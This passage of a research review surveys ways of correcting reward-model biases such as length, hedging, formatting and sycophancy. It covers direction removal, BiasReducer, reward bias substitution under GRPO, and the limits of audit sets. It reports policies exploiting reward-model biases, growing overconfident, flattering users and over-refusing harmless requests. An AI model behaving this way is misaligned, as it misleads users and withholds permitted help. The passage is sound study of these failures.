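Before the edit, the reward model scores the padded wrong answer above the concise right one. After the edit, it scores the right answer higher, and padding the right answer doesn't change its score.

Because the score is a weighted sum of the activations, the edit is equivalent to changing the weights, here from (1, 0.5) to (0.4, −0.3). The edit removes some useful information along with the bias. An improvement that raises only the first activation by 1 used to add 1 point to the score but now adds 0.4, because part of it lies in the same direction as padding.

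On the mathematics problems, the edit raised the Ai2 model's accuracy with padded solutions from 56.2 to 75.5 per cent and left its accuracy with concise ones almost unchanged. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model improved from 71.0 to 81.4 per cent with padded solutions, while the Llama-based Skywork model's accuracy barely changed. Without its preference for length, the older model did no better than guessing, and its accuracy with padded solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 per cent, about the same as with concise ones.

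Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent. Fein and colleagues conclude that the edit did no significant harm, but their test allowed for a loss of up to five points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

The same method almost eliminated the penalty for hedging, which had averaged 22.6 points, and made the remaining preference more sensible. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the Llama-based Skywork model had preferred the plain version of a right answer over the hedged one about 99 per cent of the time, whether or not it could answer the question itself. After the edit, it preferred the plain version 65 per cent of the time when it could answer the question and 34 per cent when it couldn't. Leng and colleagues had to retrain a reward model to make its preference for confidence depend on the answer.

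The right removal strength (α) varies between models. Removing the directions for "low", "medium" and "high" confidence labels at α = 1 raised the correlation between the preferred label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 for the larger Qwen-based model, but at α = 1.5 the correlation dropped to almost zero. For the Llama-based Skywork model, α = 1 was already too strong and reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13.

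### Choosing the best of 64 answers

The mathematics solutions in the audit were padded on purpose. To test whether the edit also helps with answers a policy normally writes, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and used the reward models to select the best. For the chat prompts, they calculated a new direction from the longest and shortest answers to a separate set of prompts.

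Among answers to the same chat prompt, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The answers selected by the edited models won 51.1 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons with the original models' choices. When the team subtracted Huang and colleagues' trend instead, the figure was 49.7 per cent. The edited Ai2 model did worse than its original, winning 46.2 per cent of comparisons.

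On mathematics, the edit reduced the average correlation from 0.08 to 0.01 and raised the share of correct selections from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent. Subtracting the trend lowered that share to 61.2 per cent. All of the edit's improvement came from the older model, which rose from 32.8 to 36.4 per cent. None of the newer models changed by more than 0.2 points.

The newer models had little length bias to remove here, because their scores were almost unrelated to length across the 64 solutions the policy wrote naturally. The penalty found in the audit is real, but it mostly affects solutions much wordier than this policy produces. A policy might start writing such solutions under long training, so a small effect in best-of-64 doesn't show how the edit would perform in reinforcement learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* later re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models and found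 failures that the original audits had missed.

### Why the edit did not work on sycophancy

To correct sycophancy, the team removed the direction that separates agreeing with the user's suggestion from disagreeing. On a collection of reasoning tasks, this reduced the larger Qwen-based model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 36.5 to 16.0 per cent. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it also reduced acceptance of right suggestions from 57.0 to 16.8 per cent. On mathematics, the edit made the Ai2 model accept wrong suggestions more often (88.7 per cent, up from 75.6) and right ones much less often (27.6 per cent, down from 96.3).

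Removing a direction from a reward model eliminates that direction's effect on every answer's score. This suits padding, which rarely deserves a higher score. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so correcting it this way would require a direction that separates agreeing with a false claim from agreeing with a true one.

Fein and colleagues looked for such directions by training simple classifiers on the activations, and scored the classifiers by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers scored 0.84 to 1.00 at telling long answers from short ones, and 0.81 to 1.00 at telling hedged answers from direct ones. After the team removed a single direction, the scores fell to 0.51 to 0.77 for length and 0.52 to 0.56 for hedging. One direction therefore held most of the usable information about each property.

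The classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 on agreement with false and true claims before the team removed anything. This test was harder than the one for length because the classifier had to tell wrong answers from right ones, not just long from short. A classifier might easily separate agreement from disagreement, but that wouldn't help because good and bad agreement lie in much the same direction, so removing one removes the other.

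### Switching off features and neurons

Other researchers have targeted smaller components inside the model. SteerRM, by Sun and colleagues, uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that translates a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning. For example, one responds to the asterisks that mark bold type.

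The team compared 500 answers with and without Markdown formatting and ranked the features by how strongly and consistently they responded to the formatting. During scoring, SteerRM sets the top ten features to zero and translates the result back into activations. Most of the highest-ranked features were in the first few layers, where a model processes the surface of the text.

Across six reward models, SteerRM raised accuracy on RM-Bench by 7.3 points on Hard and lowered it by 5.1 on Easy and 1.0 on Normal. Judgement of content hardly changed, so the narrower gap between Easy and Hard reflects a weaker preference for style. A large gap remained, partly because the Hard answers also differ in length, which SteerRM doesn't target.

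Sun and colleagues argue that a sparse autoencoder is necessary. When they instead subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain activations, overall accuracy fell to between 48 and 60 per cent. But this cruder edit subtracts the same amount from every answer and disturbs every later layer. Fein and colleagues remove only as much as each answer contains, and only at the last layer, so the cruder edit's failure isn't evidence against their method.

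An edit designed for one reward model can also overcorrect another. When the team switched off the features found in a Skywork model in a related model, Tulu, accuracy on Hard rose from 33.9 to 62.3 per cent, but accuracy on Easy fell from 91.9 to 54.2 per cent and on Normal by ten points. After the edit, Tulu slightly penalised the richer style and was worse at judging content.

Shinoda and colleagues edit individual neurons with a method called CIRM. They look for neurons whose activity rises or falls with one of five style features: length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and word overlap with the prompt. CIRM holds these neurons at their median values during scoring, so they can't contribute to a difference between two answers' scores. It affects fewer than 2 per cent of a model's neurons.

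CIRM had little effect on RM-Bench. GRM's accuracy on the Hard subset rose from 45.7 to 47.6 per cent, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8 to 49.0. CIRM avoided the reversal caused by subtracting the length trend mainly because it changed so little.

Even so, editing the reward models improved the policies. The team used each reward model to choose training pairs for a Llama policy, then trained the policy on them with DPO. With GRM, editing raised the policy's length-adjusted win rate from 37.5 to 41.9 per cent and its ordinary win rate from 47.5 to 50.1. With FsfairX, the length-adjusted rate rose from 37.8 to 39.5 and the ordinary rate from 49.7 to 51.2. The answers were about as long as before, so the improvement didn't come from less padding.

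Subtracting the length trend from FsfairX's scores made the answers about a fifth shorter. The length-adjusted win rate rose further, to 43.1 per cent, but the ordinary win rate fell to 47.1 per cent. Which correction looks better depends on how much of the judge's preference for long answers one considers legitimate.

### BiasReducer, and a comparison with retraining

Editing is cheaper than retraining, but few studies compare the two on the same reward models. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, do so for five models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. Their method changes only the weights *w* that turn the last activations into a score:

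*w*′ = *w* − λ (*w*·*c* / *c*·*c*) *c*

The direction *c* describes how the activations vary with a style feature. At λ = 1, BiasReducer removes this direction completely, as Fein and colleagues' edit does at α = 1. The two methods differ in how they find directions and decide which to remove.

BiasReducer covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. An encoder trained on about 54,000 Skywork pairs learns to track each one, using simple measurements such as word count and, for most features, rewrites that add or remove the feature. For each feature, BiasReducer chooses the value of λ that changes scores the most without reducing accuracy on other Skywork pairs by more than two points. On a new dataset, it ranks the features by how strongly the scores depend on them and how much each edit would change the scores, then applies up to four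 edits. It uses the new answers and their scores, but not data on which answers people preferred.

The team tested it on RM-Bench Hard, JudgeBiasBench and its own Arena-StyleConflict. JudgeBiasBench covers superficial signs of quality, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 real pairs of answers in which people preferred the shorter one, although the other was at least 30 per cent longer and had at least as much formatting.

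For comparison, the team retrained the same reward models in two ways, once with recombined pairs in the style of RRM and once with counterfactual pairs for the features that BiasReducer edits. The table gives average accuracy over the five models.

| Correction | RM-Bench Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Retraining, RRM-style pairs | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
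| Retraining, counterfactual pairs | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| One edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| Up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

Editing clearly did better on average, though RRM-style retraining beat it on JudgeBiasBench for two of the five reward models. The team built both retraining baselines itself, and neither exactly reproduces the original method. RRM normally trains a reward model from the start, but here the team used it to continue training a finished one. Unlike the retrained models, BiasReducer could also adapt to the answers in each test. The results show that editing can compete with retraining, but they don't show that retraining works poorly when its own developers set it up.

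Two of the tests also can't detect overcorrection. In RM-Bench Hard, the answer labelled better is always the plainer one. In Arena-StyleConflict it is always the shorter one, so a reward model that always preferred the shorter answer would score 100 per cent. The paper doesn't report results for RM-Bench's Easy or Normal sets, which would have shown whether the style bias had reversed.

BiasReducer allows λ to exceed 1, which turns a bonus into a penalty. For the Qwen-based model on Arena-StyleConflict, it edited length with λ = 1.5, which reverses the original preference along that direction and makes it half as strong. The single-edit version raised this model's accuracy by 16.4 points, but by only 4.0 when the team fixed λ at 1, so much of the gain seems to come from penalising length. The two-point limit on lost accuracy restrains such penalties on ordinary pairs but doesn't prevent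 them.

The feature names are also approximate. For the same reward model, BiasReducer ranked sycophancy as the most important feature on RM-Bench Hard, where the answers differ mainly in length and formatting. On average, the encoder's measures have a correlation of only 0.55 with the features they represent. The "sycophancy" edit probably removes something broader than sycophancy, so its success doesn't contradict Fein and colleagues' finding that agreement is hard to correct this way.

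### What the edited scores did to policies

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the edits improved a chatbot's answers. They used one reward model, based on Mistral 7B, to choose among answers from two small policies. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged the results, with instructions not to reward style.

When the reward model selected from 256 answers, editing it reduced the share of selected answers that the judge considered needlessly wordy from 65 to 59 per cent for Qwen3-4B, and from 74 to 62 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. The selected answers were about 15 per cent shorter. Their average quality barely changed, staying at about 5.0 out of 10 for Qwen and 4.5 for Llama.

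The team then trained both policies by reinforcement learning and tested them on 100 new prompts.

| Policy and reward model | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly wordy | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen, original scores | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| Qwen, edited scores | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama, before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
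| Llama, original scores | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama, edited scores | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

This is better evidence than accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, because it measures what the policies learned to write. The edit prevented most of the growth in Qwen's answers and made Llama's less wordy than before training, with no loss of quality in either. The differences in wordiness are a little more than twice their standard errors. The differences in sycophancy are less certain, because they are only four answers for Qwen and eight for Llama. The reward model was also a favourable choice, because editing had improved it more than any other on Arena-StyleConflict.

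The judge was also set up to check for unsupported confidence, but the paper reports no results for that check. A policy that became less wordy but more overconfident could therefore look like a success in this table.

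## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In the main experiment of *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues subtracted a length penalty from a reward model's scores and used the adjusted scores to train a small chatbot. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also stated more confidence in its factual answers and got more of them wrong. They call this outcome reward bias substitution.

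The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the reward model was the 8-billion-parameter Llama-based one from Skywork's V2 series. The team used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt, here four, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. The reward was

reward = score − λ × (tokens / 100)

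With λ set to 8, an answer 50 tokens longer had to score four points higher to get the same reward. The team tried three values of λ and trained four policies with each, using different random seeds.

They then tested the policies on questions outside the training data. On TriviaQA, each policy gave an answer and the probability that it was right. The last row of the table comes from a sycophancy test in which the user challenges the policy's answer.

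| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Right answers that became wrong when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

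Policies trained with reinforcement learning but no length penalty matched the starting model on accuracy and confidence. The harm appeared only with the penalty, and testing on multiple-choice questions alone would not have revealed it.

The model became more overconfident mainly because its accuracy fell. The gap between its average confidence and its accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. Accuracy fell by 15 points, while confidence rose by four. The fall in AUROC shows that the confidence ratings also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

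The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 29 to 52 per cent. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would explain only about three points either way, so the four policies must have differed a lot, and some may have lost much less accuracy than the average suggests.

Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps because the team cut off training answers at 256 tokens. The weaker penalty brought the length back to about where it started, and its effects on confidence and accuracy were at or near the edge of statistical significance. The clear damage came with the strongest penalty, λ = 8, which pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effects of penalising length than about the effects of removing an unearned bonus for it.

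Lamparth and colleagues used TriviaQA accuracy as a proxy for the true quality of the policy's answers. They didn't have anyone judge the chat answers the penalty shortened, so they can't rule out that some users would have preferred them.

### How removing one bonus can raise another feature

As explained earlier, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/τ). Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of features, and that these features follow a joint bell curve in the starting model's answers. Training then moves the average of each feature by

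shift = (1/τ) × Σ (covariance with feature *k* × weight of feature *k*)

where the sum runs over all the features, including the one whose shift is being calculated. A feature can therefore move even if the reward model gives it no weight, because it tends to occur together with one that has weight.

Take two features, length and confidence, each with a variance of 1. Longer answers contain more hedging, so let the correlation between the two be −0.5. The reward model gives length a weight of 1 and confidence a weight of 0.5, and τ is 1.

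| Scores used for training | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 | −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 |
| Weight on length removed | 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 | 0 + 0.5 = +0.5 |
| Weight on length changed from 1 to −1 | −1 − 0.25 = −1.25 | 0.5 + 0.5 = +1 |
| Both weights removed | 0 | 0 |

With the original scores, the bonus for confidence makes the policy more confident, but the bonus for length cancels this out by favouring long, hedged answers. A check for overconfidence would therefore find none. Removing the length bonus removes this offset, so confidence rises by 0.5 even though the confidence bonus has the same weight as before. A penalty strong enough to reverse the preference for length raises confidence by twice as much.

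The assumptions behind the example are plausible. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which language models wrote longer answers when they were uncertain, and Leng and colleagues found that reward models favour high stated confidence. But the GRPO experiment doesn't show that this mechanism was at work. The team didn't measure whether the reward model's scores rose with confidence on the answers the policy was writing, or whether those answers contained fewer hedges. They suggest testing this directly by comparing answers to the same prompt and checking whether confidence predicts the score when length is held constant.

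The mechanism also doesn't explain by itself why the policy gave wrong answers to questions it used to get right. It may have begun to refuse or evade some trivia questions, which would count as wrong. The team considers this unlikely but didn't count refusals.

A length correction could also affect sycophancy. The team analysed 14,375 answers from eight chatbots to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. After adjustment for the chatbot and the post, answers that endorsed the writer's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't. A preference for short answers could therefore favour flattery, although the sycophancy test in the GRPO experiment found no clear change.

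Policies have also exploited other features under a length penalty. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, used the same kind of penalty with three other models, and answer quality still declined late in training. The remaining fault was that the policies were too cautious and refused too much. The paper gives examples of this but no count of refusals with and without the penalty.

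A fixed length penalty leaves the reward model unchanged, whereas calibration training on corrected preference data can change the model's weights on many features and improve its judgement of content. Training on pairs aimed only at length would produce a result like the second row of the table, with the bonus for confidence still in place. Ties that vary in many features at once are meant to produce something closer to the last row. Testing this would require repeating the GRPO experiment with a reward model retrained on corrected data.

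### Five possible outcomes

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies corrections by comparing a policy trained on the original scores with one trained on the corrected scores. The classification depends on whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether any unwanted feature other than the target changed.

| Change in true quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
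|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution |

The policies trained with the strongest penalty belong in the bottom right cell because their confidence rose and their accuracy on TriviaQA fell. If their confidence had not risen, the same loss of accuracy would count as overcorrection.

The definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests, because it includes changes in either direction. A length correction that lowered quality and also made the policy less flattering would count as substitution, even though no new bias had replaced the old one. A report of substitution should therefore state which feature changed and whether it increased or decreased.

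### Why an audit set can't settle the matter

Most tests of a corrected reward model use an audit set, a fixed collection of answers that the policy didn't write. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated from an audit set can reliably distinguish success, success with side effects, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known, and adding answers or style features doesn't help.

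The proof varies only the starting policy, keeping the audit set, the reward model, the correction and the definition of quality fixed. Suppose the score is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each weighted 1, and the correction removes the length term. By the rule for shifts, with τ at 1, confidence and quality then each change by minus their correlation with length in the starting policy's answers.

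| Starting policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The proof uses a positive correlation between length and the second feature, so that feature falls in its version of B and C. Reversing the sign, as here, doesn't affect the argument.)

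Every audit score is the same in all four cases because the audit set hasn't changed. The outcome depends on how features correlate in the starting policy's own writing, and answers from other sources don't show that. A company that publishes a corrected reward model therefore can't promise the same result to every developer who uses it.

The theorem establishes only that such policies exist, and there is evidence that audit scores still help. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, which the team also cites, describes an experiment with ten reward models of varying accuracy. Their accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with the results of PPO. Accuracy was therefore a useful predictor, though reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

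The theorem also assumes that the starting policy did not write the audit answers. If it did, a developer who knows τ can weight each answer by e^(score/τ) to estimate what the trained policy will write. The estimate becomes unreliable when training leads the policy to write answers it rarely wrote before.

Benchmarks that only count correct rankings also can't show how the spread of the scores affects training. Doubling every score, for example, leaves all the rankings unchanged, but training then behaves as if τ had been halved, so the policy moves further from its starting point. Corrections usually alter the spread, so the team recommends reporting it before and after a correction.

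### The evidence that is enough

A companion theorem shows that, to identify the outcome, a developer needs to measure only the average quality and the average of every unwanted feature in both policies' answers. This follows almost immediately from the definitions, which use the same averages, but developers can use it to decide what to collect.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest running best-of-N selection or brief reinforcement learning with the original and corrected scores. They recommend starting from at least two policies of different origins and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality. If quality falls, the developer should try weaker versions of the correction. An improvement at half strength would show that the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something useful.

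The choice of audit set matters when the correction is estimated from it. In one of the team's simulations, the score curved upwards with length, so its slope was positive for average answers and negative for very short ones. With the same starting policy and reward model, a correction fitted to average answers subtracted a bonus for length and made the policy worse, while one fitted to very short answers added a bonus for length and made the policy better, though with side effects.

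Even the recommended measurements can miss a failure, because averages can hide opposite changes. Suppose a policy is right half the time and states 80 per cent confidence when it is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. If a correction swaps those two figures, the ratings become misleading, because the policy is now more confident when it is wrong. But average confidence stays at 70 per cent, so by the definitions above confidence hasn't changed. AUROC would reveal the problem, as it helped to in the GRPO experiment.

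The guarantee also covers only the features on the developer's list, so a developer who tracks length, confidence and sycophancy can't rule out a shift towards some other fault. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, an audit of the same Skywork model that the team used for GRPO, suggests that these faults can vary widely. It tested 17 candidate features by rewriting answers without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 that a stronger language model marked down, including invented quotations, false supporting details and triple spaces between words.

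### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two corrections described earlier: Huang and colleagues' subtraction of the length trend and Fein and colleagues' removal of a direction. The comparison wasn't neutral, because Lamparth and Fein had both worked on direction removal. Lamparth and colleagues used the standard setting for Huang's method without tuning it to each reward model.

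The averages match the pattern Fein and colleagues reported. Subtracting the trend almost eliminated the correlation between score and length across all chat answers together (from 0.316 to 0.037), but not among answers to the same prompt. The effect on the correlations within prompts varied between reward models.

| Reward model | Chat, before | Chat, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after |
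|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.30 | +0.02 |
| Ai2, 8 billion | −0.06 | −0.10 | +0.03 | +0.15 |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion (Llama) | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.02 | +0.11 |
| Skywork V2, 8 billion (Qwen3) | +0.07 | −0.14 | −0.01 | +0.13 |
| Skywork V2, 0.6 billion (Qwen3) | +0.09 | −0.23 | −0.02 | +0.07 |

On chat prompts, the correlation ended up negative for all four newer models, though it had started positive for three of them. On mathematics, the same method made all four favour longer solutions more strongly than before. A single figure for length bias, averaged over both kinds of prompt, would hide these changes.

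The effects on the selected answers were mixed. On chat, subtracting the trend significantly lowered the length-adjusted win rate for two of the five reward models and significantly raised it for two others. The chat losses were small, less than two points below an even split. The largest loss was on mathematics, where the Ai2 model's share of correct selections fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. Removing the direction improved the chat results for every reward model except Ai2's.

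The failures could be overcorrection or substitution. The team can't tell which, because their re-test didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or any other untargeted feature in the selected answers, even though they ask others for this kind of evidence.

### Thirty methods, none with all the evidence

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing bias in preference learning to see how common this gap is. None had enough evidence to show that it worked.

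For five methods, the team found a setting in which the policy's answers got worse. These include the length balancing that Singhal and colleagues tried and the two methods in the re-test. Another 12, including ODIN, RRM, Crome, and Kim and colleagues' counterfactual pairs, improved the policy's answers by some measure, but their developers didn't check a full list of other features. The evidence for the remaining 13 doesn't isolate the correction's effect on a policy. Wang and colleagues, for example, reweighted the Skywork data but didn't train a policy.

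Besides length, Crome's developers tracked refusals of harmless requests under best-of-N selection. For every number of candidates, refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common with Crome than with the ordinary reward model. The increase is small, but a win rate doesn't show this kind of side effect.

None of the 30 methods in the survey came with a measurement of the resulting policy's confidence, although reward models' preference for confidence was already well known. Leng and colleagues did measure policy confidence, but their method targets confidence and isn't in the survey.

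Many of these methods may have worked as intended, and the survey doesn't show that they failed. But their published results would look much the same if some of the improvement had come with a new fault. The survey's standard is demanding, since no finite experiment can prove that every other feature stayed exactly the same. A developer can only show that any change was smaller than some margin.

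### Length-controlled win rates and style control

Two widely used evaluations do examine the answers that policies write, and both try to discount style. The first is the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference chatbot. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both chatbots' answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

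log-odds of a win = model term + length term + instruction term

The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers and levels off when the difference is large. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is. Setting the length term to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the adjusted win rate. If a chatbot wins 65 per cent of comparisons, its lead in log-odds is 0.62. If the regression attributes 0.4 of this to length, the remaining 0.22 corresponds to a win rate of about 55 per cent.

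The adjustment makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told a version of GPT-4 to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent, but its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6. The adjustment also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 chatbots.

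Length still has some influence on the adjusted win rate. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied only the length requested of one model, and the model's score ranged from 23 to 29 per cent. Some of that difference may be deserved, because a very short answer can leave out useful information. But a correction that only changes the length of a policy's answers could move this score by a few points.

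The second evaluation is Chatbot Arena's own leaderboard, which ranks chatbots with the same Bradley–Terry rule that reward models use. The rule gives each chatbot a strength that predicts how often it wins. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds style features to the regression that estimates these strengths, namely length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. With these included, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

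The fitted weights also show that leaving out one feature can inflate the weight on another. With all four in the regression, length had a weight of 0.249 and lists had 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose to 0.111, because answers with more lists also tend to be longer. Any unmeasured feature can have the same effect. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational and that something else may raise both length and quality. For example, a worked explanation of a reasoning problem makes an answer longer and better, so the weight on length may include part of the explanation's value.

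In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, LMArena later added emojis and positive or negative tone to the regression because recent chatbots had become more emotionally expressive. The rankings changed again, with Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropping and Claude 3.7 rising. Even after controlling for length and formatting, LMArena found that positive language had a small positive weight and negative language a negative one, while emojis had almost no effect.

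Both evaluations use policies' own answers, so the theorem about audit sets doesn't apply to them, and they provide useful evidence about quality. But each gives a chatbot a single score, which doesn't show whether a correction has changed how confident or flattering the chatbot is. Such a change may even raise the score. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which people were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive text, so a policy whose answers had become shorter, more assertive and less accurate could win more length-adjusted comparisons.
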